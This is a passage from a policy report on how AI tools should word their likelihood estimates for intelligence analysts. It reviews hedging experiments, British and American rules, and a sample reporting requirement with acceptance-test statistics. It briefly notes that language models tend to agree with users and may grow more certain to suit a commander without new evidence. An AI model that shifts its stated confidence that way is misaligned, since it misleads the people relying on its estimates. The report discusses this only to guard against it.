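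These experiments measure three outcomes that people often confuse. Trust is an attitude, such as believing that a system is competent or wanting to use it again, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often people follow the advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If people always believed a system, it would score high on trust and reliance but mislead them whenever it was wrong.

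### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured all three outcomes. In the study, 404 American crowdworkers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including web searches. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search assistant, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

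The assistant never hedged for one group. For the other two, half of its answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
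|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the assistant's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Belief that the assistant is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the assistant less often and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. In the questionnaire, neither kind of hedge significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the assistant was. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the assistant, even though they did better with it.

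People without the assistant did best and took less time. This result is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because the assistant was wrong on half of the questions.

Because each question had only two possible answers, the accuracy figures also show how often people gave the same answer as the assistant when it was right and when it was wrong.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
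| No AI (reached the same answer independently) | 78% | 35% |
| Assistant never hedged | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

People who saw impersonal hedges accepted unhedged wrong answers as often as people who saw no hedges, but people who saw first-person hedges accepted them less often. First-person hedges therefore seem to have made people warier of the assistant as a whole, while impersonal hedges seem to have mainly affected the answers that contained them. People's explanations fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the assistant's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or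 conflicting sources.

This comparison comes from an exploratory analysis and might not replicate. It matters here because the official terms are impersonal. "An attack is likely" describes the attack, not the writer's state of mind. If the pattern is real, using such terms could make readers cautious about a doubtful answer without making them distrust the good ones.

### When a hedge does harm

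The hedges improved accuracy partly because the assistant was wrong so often. They also made people reject some right answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when it was right. If the share of right answers is *p*, and people react in the same way, the hedge improves accuracy only if:

15.2 × (1 − *p*) > 11.7 × *p*

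Putting an impersonal hedge on every answer improves users' accuracy only when the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit is about 74%. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, an impersonal hedge on every answer would reduce its users' accuracy from about 89% to 80%. These limits are rough because they are calculated from small, uncertain differences. But they show why a company can't make a good system safer just by having it say "I'm not sure" before every answer, and why the hedges have to go on the answers that are most often wrong.

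A graded scale should help, since a reader can respond differently to "very likely" and "roughly even chance". Kim and colleagues tested only the presence or absence of a hedge, so their results don't show whether people would respond to finer differences in stated confidence.

### Plain answers and misplaced assurance

Most answers from an assistant contain no hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people treat such answers. They showed 25 Americans difficult questions about capital cities, each with the beginning of an answer from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's…". The participants decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They didn't see the city that Marvin named, so they had to judge mainly by the wording.

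People relied on an AI called Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain ("I'm certain it's…"), and about as often when it stated the answer plainly ("The answer is…"). When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. So when an AI leaves out its uncertainty, people treat its answer much as if it had said it was certain.

People were more divided over whether to rely on an AI's answer when its wording fell between assurance and doubt. Most estimative terms fall in this middle range, so an AI following an official scale would often use the kind of wording that people respond to least consistently.

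The researchers then tested whether people learn from experience. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and found out after every round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer. In one group, Marvin always used confident wording for right answers and uncertain wording for wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, people in that group relied on 99% of the confident answers and 1% of the uncertain ones.

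The other two groups each saw five answers with misleading wording in the first 20 rounds. Marvin sounded sure of wrong answers in the overconfident group and doubtful about right ones in the underconfident group. The wording was accurate for the remaining 30 rounds.

| Group | Good choices in the rounds with misplaced wording | Good choices in the later, accurate rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
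| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

The underconfident group recovered fully, but people in the overconfident group, who had lost points by believing assured answers, still made worse choices after the wording became accurate. They also relied on answers worded as doubtful more often than the control group did (9% compared with 3%), although every such answer they saw was wrong. The earlier overconfidence had apparently made all of Marvin's wording seem less informative.

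The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't taking the task seriously. Few real assistants are as consistent as Marvin was in the accurate rounds. Still, the results suggest that an agency should test a tool's wording before analysts start using it. If the tool begins by calling too many things "almost certain", correcting the wording later may not fully restore its value.

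### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

People can judge an answer better if its wording reflects the model's uncertainty, but may not make better decisions. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 301 Americans, who read models' explanations of their answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The multiple-choice answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and the short answers to trivia questions came from GPT-4o.

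The researchers measured how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

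The researchers compared long explanations, short ones, and bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People rated an answer as more likely to be correct when its explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant hedges and then writes three paragraphs in support of a weak judgement, the length may therefore undo some of the hedge's effect.

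People gave higher estimates when the wording was more assured, as intended. To simulate an assistant whose wording reflects its model's internal probability, the researchers kept only the cases in which the two happened to match. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The multiple-choice participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and the matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. Most of them lacked the expertise to improve on the model's answer, and they chose it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

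Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could search the web. When the AI hedged in the first person, the share who reported searching rose from 23% to 34%. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can check the answer, such as an analyst with access to the original reports. Someone with no other source can still postpone a decision or risk less on it.

All three experiments used words without probabilities. In earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite, people were better at answering questions and classifying the sentiment of texts when they saw an AI's numerical confidence score. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which overconfident numbers did lasting damage, much as Marvin's overconfident wording did. But none of these experiments gave people the same AI estimate as a term, as a number and as both. Readers understand a printed range better than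 a term alone, but they may not make better decisions with it.

### Intelligence analysts and other experts

Crowdworkers answering trivia questions are a poor substitute for people whose job is to weigh doubtful evidence. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews earlier research and proposes instead to study analysts who work where mistakes have serious consequences. The report focuses on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants and many image tools.

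In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had conflicting information about an aircraft approaching their ship in the Persian Gulf. Officers reported that it was descending, but its transponder indicated a commercial flight. The crew shot down the plane, an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. An AI tool in the same position would have to convey that its sources disagreed, which a single probability would not do.

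Dreslin and Baweja review a 2020 experiment in which an assistant for medical experts highlighted cases on which experts would probably disagree and gave arguments for the competing classifications. With this assistant, the experts reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases than they did with an ordinary one. Dreslin and Baweja conclude that users benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain. British ratings of analytic confidence come with a written statement for the same purpose.

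Other studies in the review show that trust in AI and reliance on it can diverge. In one, people found AI systems more trustworthy when the systems disclosed uncertainty. In another, people relied on AI more for complex and uncertain tasks than for simple ones, but less appropriately. Their trust changed less than their reliance did. A 2025 study of intelligence analysts compared verbal probabilities with visual displays. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to the verbal probabilities but were inconsistent in every format.

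Dreslin and Baweja propose interviewing analysts at four national laboratories about how they handle uncertainty now. The analysts would also look at model outputs that express uncertainty in different ways and say how they interpret them and which they prefer. In July 2025 the plan was still under ethical review, and no interviews had taken place. The researchers suggest a later controlled experiment to measure how different formats affect participants' trust, reliance and accuracy.

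The interviews could reveal problems an experimenter wouldn't think to test, but they can't show which format leads to better decisions. People also don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they used the assistant's linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the titles as using a source. An analyst who says "I would always check an answer marked 'unlikely'" might do so less often on a busy night shift.

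### Should the wording be fixed or adapt to the reader?

An official scale uses the same term for a given probability, whoever is reading. Ulmer and colleagues instead want models to express uncertainty more as people do, adapting to the problem, the listener's knowledge and how the listener responded to earlier advice. One reason is that people differ in their tolerance for risk, so they act differently on the same hedged answer.

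The best argument for adapting the wording is that the same word can convey different probabilities in different contexts. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although both conditions were equally common. One explanation is that people expect speakers to soften bad news. An assistant that used the same word in both cases would leave its users with different estimates. Adding a number helps, but less for people who find numbers difficult.

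Fixed wording has the advantage that people can learn and check it. Marvin's users could learn how far to trust its wording because the relation between the wording and the truth stayed the same from one round to the next. If an assistant chose different words for different people, a commander might read "unlikely" while their intelligence officer read "a real possibility", and neither could tell whether the estimate had changed or only the phrasing. An auditor would also struggle to count how often "likely" statements came true if the word meant different things to different users.

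Adaptation carries a further risk with language models because they tend to agree with their users. Ulmer and colleagues cite a study in which the user's uncertainty influenced the model's. If a commander dislikes hedging, a model that learns from the commander's reactions could begin to sound more certain without any new evidence.

The two positions partly overlap. Ulmer and colleagues also want a model to use similar expressions for similarly likely events, and criticise current models for failing to do so. A system could meet both demands by always using the same term for the same probability and adapting everything else to the reader. It might give a specialist the details of the sources and a novice a short explanation, or write "3 in 100 people" for someone who finds "3%" hard to interpret. The positions still differ on whether the term itself should ever change.

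The case for fixed terms is stronger for analysts, commanders and officials, because they compare many reports and pass them on, so a phrase chosen for one reader soon reaches others. A patient who asks one question about a frightening diagnosis has no time to learn a scale, and probably nobody else will need to interpret the answer, so there is more reason to adapt the wording to the patient. The assistant should still do so only to help the patient understand the probability, not to make it sound better or worse.

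Zhou and colleagues suggest that before deploying a model, its developers could measure how people in the intended setting rely on different phrases, then adjust the model's wording to suit. A hospital and a military headquarters might end up with different wording, but everyone within each organisation would see the same terms. This wouldn't suit an agency that has to use ICD 203, although the same measurements could show which official terms its staff misread.

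### Do official terms give machine output unearned authority?

When an intelligence officer reads "very likely" in a finished report, analysts have usually weighed the evidence and reviewers have checked the wording. A language model can print the same term in a second without any comparable work. The officer might still give the model's output some of the trust that human analysts have earned.

None of the experiments described here showed people the same AI answer in official and in ordinary terms, but some indirect evidence supports the concern. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers without helping them tell which were right, so the form of an answer can raise trust without making it more accurate. Ulmer and colleagues argue that users may also take a model's numbers as more authoritative than they are. If so, "very likely (80–95%)"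 could create more unwarranted trust than "very likely" alone, even though the range makes the meaning clearer.

In a study that Dreslin and Baweja review, certifying AI systems increased novices' trust but could reduce experts' trust if they saw the certification as superficial marketing. Official estimative terms might similarly impress people who know only that intelligence services use them, while analysts who know how an AI tool works might be more sceptical.

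The effect of official terms on reliance also depends on the wording they replace. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, which leaves little room for an increase. Changing "The unit will leave" to "The unit is likely to leave" would therefore more likely reduce reliance. But readers could rely more on the new sentence if it replaced "I'm not sure, but the unit may leave," which would be a mistake if nobody had tested the estimate.

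Readers of finished intelligence who don't work with the AI tools themselves may be at the greatest risk of trusting a model's stated confidence too much. These readers are otherwise among those who benefit most from fixed terms, because they already know the vocabulary. But they learned from human analysts how often a "very likely" judgment comes true, and a model's "very likely" judgments may come true much less often.

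## What could a reporting requirement for AI systems say, and how would it be tested?

British and American officials have begun to set rules for AI in intelligence. The public rules mostly cover who is accountable for an AI system's output, and include little about how the system should word its estimates of likelihood.

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the JIC, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned a study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. It examined how analysts should present AI-enriched intelligence, meaning intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mainly analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They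 then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented threat to an election, using the output of an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

The officials scrutinised the classifier's output much more closely than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they would have used its output to start an investigation but not as the only ground for drastic action. The officials who knew the technology led the discussion, and the others were left out of parts of it. This was one scenario with a small group who knew researchers were watching, so it's better evidence of what officials ask for than of how they would decide in a crisis.

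Hughes and colleagues propose to simplify the technical information in stages. An analyst would receive measurements such as error rates, along with details of the training data. These would be reduced to the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, which the analyst would combine into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help the analyst choose a Yardstick term and write the statement of analytic confidence. Ministers would see only the finished judgement, with a technical annex available on request.

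The staged approach is sensible, but the study gives no formula for the single rating, and two tools with different faults could easily get the same one. Suppose one tool is right 95% of the time in most months but 75% in a few, and another is right 85% of the time every month. Both might be rated "moderate". An analyst using the first should find out what went wrong in the bad months, while an analyst using the second can allow for a steady error rate.

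The rating could also lead an analyst to count one weakness twice. The analyst might lower a judgement from "highly likely" to "likely" because the tool makes mistakes, and then lower the analytic confidence for the same reason. If the tool's estimates are calibrated, they already allow for its mistakes. The term "statistical confidence" also adds another meaning to "confidence", which already has too many. Giving the analyst separate measurements of accuracy and consistency would be better.

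The study also recommended that PHIA write guidance on AI uncertainty, with standard terminology and a threshold for telling ministers that AI was used. PHIA published its current analytical standards and Yardstick eleven months later, in March 2025. A search found no public PHIA guidance specifically on AI uncertainty. Individual organisations may expand on PHIA's standards, so some could have unpublished rules of their own.

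### The American rules

The American debate has centred on responsibility. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst writing at Harvard's Belfer Center, argued for amending ICD 203 in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). McMahon asked what a generative AI tool would have to do for its user to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. One requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and the other requires them to consider alternative explanations.

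His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarises this as driving "evasively" has turned information into a judgement. To meet the standard, it would have to list what the surveillance team saw, state separately that such driving may indicate counter-surveillance, and cite a source for that view. The analyst could then check whether the source applies to this case.

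McMahon's proposed amendment would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He cites studies of office workers who let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. The amendment does not cover how the tool should express likelihood, and ODNI has not added it to the published directive.

Much of its substance appeared seven months later in a separate directive, ICD 505. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes intelligence staff responsible for any analysis or decision that draws on AI, and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI system's recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. They must also audit their systems periodically and keep testing for unexpected changes in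 performance. Where relevant, developers must design the systems so that staff can follow ICD 203. That last rule comes closest to a reporting requirement, but it does not specify what an AI system must output.

Most of the directive does not apply to an unmodified chatbot that anyone can use for free on the same terms. It also exempts AI that a department such as the Department of Defense supplies to its own intelligence agency, if the tool has no intelligence use and does not run on intelligence networks. A military planning tool could therefore fall outside both ICD 505 and ICD 203, and would then need its own reporting rule.

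ODNI has been more specific about citations. Federal News Network reported that on 2 December 2024 ODNI signed ICS 206-01, a standard that tells analysts how to cite public and commercial sources, including classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so a citation should give the reader enough information to judge how far to trust the tool. The checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name and version, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. For a classifier that detects tanks, precision is the share of its "tank" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual tanks that it finds.

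These details help a reader judge the tool, but they don't give the likelihood that a particular output is right. For example, a classifier might find 95% of tanks and wrongly label 5% of other vehicles as tanks. If half the vehicles in the test are tanks, its precision is 95%. If an agency then uses it on 10,000 vehicles, of which only 1% are tanks, it finds 95 of the 100 tanks and raises 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its "tank" labels are correct. The citation could accurately report the test precision of 95%, which is "almost certain" or "very likely" under ICD 203, for a label that is "very unlikely" to be right.

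The citation for generative AI has a similar limit, because it doesn't show how often the system's answers are true. Babel Street, a software vendor, reproduces an example from the standard in which the analyst names the platform and quotes the prompt, a request for a report on Beijing.

The U.S. Code also requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards for AI models in proportion to risk. It lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition as common uses, but not forecasting. It calls for policies on enforcing performance objectives in contracts with outside suppliers. A December 2025 law requires agencies to track how their AI systems perform, according to AGORA's database summary *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), which a second editor has not yet checked.

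Practitioners continue to call for broader standards. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that tradecraft standards should cover the data an AI tool used, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and that developers should build the standards into the tools. It also warns that a very polished graphic can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. A map with a sharp red line around "enemy positions" could do this without any estimative terms, so a rule about wording alone would not cover it.

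Companies that build general assistants publish rules for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) has a rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty whenever it ought to affect what the user does. Under Anthropic's constitution (2026), Claude models should be calibrated and open about how confident they are. These aims don't tie terms such as "likely" to probability bands, so an auditor could not use them to score an assistant's "likely" statements.

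### Who should choose the term?

A requirement could let the AI system use estimative terms itself, or have it supply a number and the evidence and leave the choice of term to a human analyst.

| | The machine gives the term | The analyst chooses the term |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | suits thousands of outputs a day | suits a limited number of judgements |
| Consistency | the same number always gets the same term | depends on the analyst |
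| Information the machine lacks | stays out of the estimate | can change the estimate |
| Main risk | readers assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence | the analyst approves the number without checking it |

Suppose a tool puts the chance of an attack this month at 70%, and the analyst knows from a secret source that ceasefire talks have begun. If the tool writes "an attack is likely", the analyst has to notice the sentence and overrule it. If the tool instead gives 70% and lists its sources, the analyst can see that none of them mentions the talks, lower the estimate to 40%, and write "unlikely" with an explanation.

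An analyst who has nothing to add to the tool's estimate only discards information by turning 70% into "likely", and may introduce an error by choosing a neighbouring term. The tool's number should therefore stay in the record and, where the rules allow, in the report.

If a person can't choose each term, a fixed table should convert the system's confidence number into one, and people should check a sample of the results. For example, nobody can pick a term for each of 10,000 labelled images a day, and a chat assistant's user has no analyst to consult.

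American intelligence staff remain accountable under either design, since ICD 505 makes them responsible for whatever they derive from AI. But it's hard to see how an analyst could take responsibility for "very likely" without knowing the basis for it. McMahon's amendment would require an explanation of the reasoning and evidence, which an analyst can give much more easily if the tool provides both along with its numerical estimate.

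Accountability can also discourage analysts from disagreeing with the tool. If the tool gives a 70% chance of an attack, the analyst changes this to "unlikely" and the attack happens, the record shows that the analyst was wrong. An analyst who had copied the tool's estimate could have blamed the tool. After a few such cases, analysts might stop correcting the tool, and the agency would lose the benefit of their judgment. One remedy is to score the tool's estimates and the analysts' revised estimates separately. If the revised estimates have a lower Brier score over a few hundred cases, managers have good reason to defend analysts who depart from the tool, even when they are wrong in a particular case.

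### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst may treat an AI system's "likely" as a second opinion when it rests on the same evidence as the analyst's own judgment. Suppose the analyst starts from even odds, reads three reports and puts the chance that a unit will move at 70%, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Independent evidence of the same strength would multiply the odds by 2.33 again, giving 5.44, or a probability of 84%. The American term would change from "likely" to "very likely".

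Now suppose an AI tool reads the same three reports and says the unit is "likely" to move, also at 70%. The analyst has learned that the tool interprets the reports the same way, which is mildly reassuring, but has no new evidence about the unit. The estimate should stay close to 70%. An analyst who mistakes the tool for an independent source will raise it to 84%, and one who also consults a second tool built on the same model could reach 93%.

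The error can grow as reports circulate. If the analyst's "very likely" enters a database that the tool searches the next day, the tool may count it as a fourth report and raise its estimate. Hughes and colleagues describe a related loop in which a biased model influences what data an agency collects, and the model's confidence in its predictions then rises because the new data share the bias. Several agencies could also appear to have reached the same judgment independently when they all used the same model.

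An analyst can't detect any of this from a bare "likely", but can see which sources are new if the tool lists them. If the tool used the three familiar reports and one intercept that the analyst hasn't seen, the analyst should read the intercept and judge how much it changes the assessment. The analyst should not count the tool's overall estimate as further evidence.

Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which a first figure has too much influence on later ones. In their example, decision-makers remain alarmed by an AI report of an imminent attack even after human analysts judge the risk to be lower. An analyst could guard against this by writing down an estimate before seeing the tool's. That takes extra time, so it makes most sense for major judgements. The written estimates also give the agency a record of what its analysts concluded without the tool.

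### A sample requirement

The requirement below is an unofficial example for a system that supplies estimates to analysts who work under ICD 203.

> 1. The system shall state an event and a date clearly enough that two people who have not seen the estimate could agree on whether the event happened by then.
>
> 2. The system shall give the likelihood as a number, followed by the ICD 203 term and its defined range. The number shall be no more precise than the test record supports. The system shall take the term from a fixed table.
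>
> 3. The system shall state the basis of the estimate in a separate sentence. It shall give the number and age of its sources, identify any that share an origin or come from another AI system, and report how often similar estimates came true in tests. It shall not use the word "confidence".
>
> 4. If an estimate falls on the boundary between two bands, the system shall use the term for the higher band. If the scale has no term for an estimate, the system shall print the number alone. It shall not print a number more extreme than its tests support.
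>
> 5. The system shall give no likelihood if the case lies outside the conditions of its tests, or if anyone has changed the model or its instructions since the last test. It shall instead give the reason and the evidence it found.
>
> 6. The system shall store the unrounded estimate, the model version, the instructions and the sources.

For a tool that watches a naval base, the result might read:

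> There is about a 70% chance that the frigate will leave port for more than 24 hours before 30 November. This is "likely" (defined as 55–80%). The estimate is based on 14 satellite images, the latest two days old. It uses no reports from inside the port. Of 320 earlier forecasts at about 70%, 227 came true (71%).

The first clause is harder to write than it looks. Without "for more than 24 hours", judges could disagree about whether a frigate that went out for two hours of engine trials had left port. Many real intelligence questions are harder to define. "Tension will increase" can't be scored, so a developer who wants to test such a statement has to replace it with something observable, such as the recall of an ambassador.

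The second clause puts the number first because the system already has it, and adds the term because the directive requires one. The words "defined as" are meant to keep readers from misreading printed ranges, a problem Mandel and Irwin warned about. The table is fixed because language models choose terms inconsistently.

The third clause leaves the rating of analytic confidence to the analyst and makes double counting easier to spot.

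Under a British version of the fourth clause, a system would print only the number for an estimate of 52% or 78%, which fall in gaps between the Yardstick's bands. The limit on extreme numbers would stop a classifier from reporting 99% for an unfamiliar vehicle, such as the snow-covered harvester. Under the fifth clause, the classifier would probably give no likelihood for such a vehicle.

A refusal under the fifth clause should still be useful:

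> This report gives no likelihood because ice covers part of the harbour, and nobody has tested the system on images with ice. Two tugs have moved alongside the frigate since yesterday. The images are attached.

If the system reported nothing, the analyst might miss the tugs. If it printed "likely" anyway, the analyst would have no reason to suspect that the ice had made the estimate worthless.

Suppliers could abuse this clause. A tool that answers the 300 easiest of 1,000 cases and refuses the rest may look very accurate while doing little work. The agency should require the refusal rate alongside accuracy, and have people check what happened in the refused cases. It should also plant unfamiliar cases in the test, such as icy harbours or ships under camouflage nets, and count how often the tool gives a likelihood when it should refuse.

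### How many cases does an acceptance test need?

An agency shouldn't let a system call anything "very likely" until testing has shown that 80–95% of the statements it labels that way come true. Hughes and colleagues suggest a general accreditation programme for AI systems in intelligence, with each organisation separately approving a system for its own problem. Organisations should test estimative terms during this separate approval, because calibration varies from one subject to another.

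The term-by-term audit described earlier compares the share of statements that came true with the term's band. An acceptance test has to decide in advance how many statements that comparison needs. If a share *p* of *n* statements came true, the 95% interval for the true rate is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose 88% of a tool's "very likely" statements come true in the test. With 50 cases, the interval runs from 79% to 97%, which extends beyond the American band at both ends. With 100 cases, it runs from about 82% to 94% and just fits, though a stricter formula puts the lower limit almost exactly at 80%.

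Narrower bands need more cases. A tool whose "almost certain" statements (95–99%) come true 97% of the time needs about 280 cases. The table below gives the smallest number of cases for which the interval fits inside each band when the observed rate is in the middle of the band. The table treats the approximate British limits as exact.

| ICD 203 term | Cases | UK term | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
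| unlikely (20–45%) | 54 | unlikely (25–35%) | 323 |
| roughly even chance (45–55%) | 385 | realistic possibility (40–50%) | 381 |
| likely (55–80%) | 54 | likely (55–75%) | 88 |
| very likely (80–95%) | 75 | highly likely (80–90%) | 196 |
| almost certain (95–99%) | 280 | almost certain (95–100%) | 150 |

Showing that a tool uses "unlikely" correctly takes six times as many cases under the British scale as under the American one, because the British scale defines the word more narrowly. A finer scale gives readers more information, but a developer needs much more evidence to justify using it.

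Even these figures are too low for planning, because they assume that the test result lands near the middle of the band. Suppose a tool with a true rate of 88% is tested on 100 cases. By the formula above, the interval fits inside the "very likely" band only if the tool gets 87 or 88 right. The chance of that is about 23%, so the test would usually fail an acceptable tool. With 200 cases, the tool would pass about 84% of the time. For "almost certain" at a true rate of 97%, a similar chance of passing takes around 800 cases.

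The agency should therefore allow for three outcomes. The tool may use the term if the whole interval lies inside the band, and may not if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses a boundary, as it does for 44 correct out of 50, the test is inconclusive. The agency could then continue testing the tool on more cases, with the results visible only to the testers.

The agency should also set the number of cases before the test begins. A supplier who checks the score after every case and stops as soon as the tool passes can get a poor tool accepted by luck.

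The cases also have to be reasonably independent. A hundred photographs of ten convoys count as fewer than a hundred separate tests, because whatever confuses the tool about one truck in a convoy will probably confuse it about the next. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten photographs per convoy and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 photographs count as only 100/3.7, or about 27, independent cases, which is far too few to approve the tool's use of "very likely".

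Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. The agency should also require the tool to earn a better Brier score than it would by giving every ship the average departure rate, and should compare the tool with analysts who answer the same questions without it.

The test result also goes out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that found machine-learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as the data they were used on drifted from their training data. Suppose 10 "very likely" forecasts are resolved each week. A test with 200 cases then takes 20 weeks, and if the supplier updates the model every three months, the agency will never finish testing a version before the next one arrives. Under the fifth clause of the sample requirement, the tool would then never give a likelihood. The contract should therefore let the agency keep a tested version in use until its replacement has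 passed.

### Rare and one-off events

The test works for subjects that supply plenty of cases, such as ships and vehicles, but it fails for many of the events that matter most to governments. If a warning tool rates an invasion "very likely" twice a year, collecting 200 cases will take a century, and both the tool and the armies will change in that time.

A tool that correctly rates most possible invasions as remote chances produces more statements, but testers learn little from most of them. At a rate of 1%, 100 statements would on average include one invasion. If there are none, the result is consistent with any true rate up to about 3%, so testers can't tell whether the tool's 1% should have been 0.1% or 2%. That difference matters to someone deciding how many troops to keep on alert.

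A one-off event gives even less information. Suppose one tool put the chance of a coup at 87.5%, another put it at 67.5%, and the coup took place. The outcome was 1.3 times as probable on the first tool's estimate as on the second's, so someone who had thought the tools equally good should now put the chance that the first is better at only about 56%.

Testers can partly get around this by pooling a tool's forecasts of elections, strikes and troop movements, much as Mandel and Barnes pooled the Canadian unit's forecasts. But a good pooled score supports the tool's estimate of an invasion only if invasions are about as predictable as the other events in the pool, and there may be too few invasions to check whether they are.

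Testers can also use simulated crises to check whether a tool responds sensibly to new evidence, for example by raising its estimate of the likelihood of war when reserves mobilise. These tests can't show that a 70% estimate is right about a real government, because the people who wrote the simulation decided how often mobilisation leads to war in it.

If an agency applies the fifth clause strictly, the system will therefore give no likelihood for most of the questions that reach a president or prime minister. It can still gather the reports, identify those that repeat one another and show which assumptions the answer depends on. The analyst must then supply the estimate. The analyst's record on such questions is usually also too short to test, but a reader can question the analyst about the reasoning, and the analyst will have to answer for it later. An agency might reasonably want the system's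 number too, for the analyst to challenge. In that case it should mark the number as untested, keep it out of the finished report and give it no estimative term.
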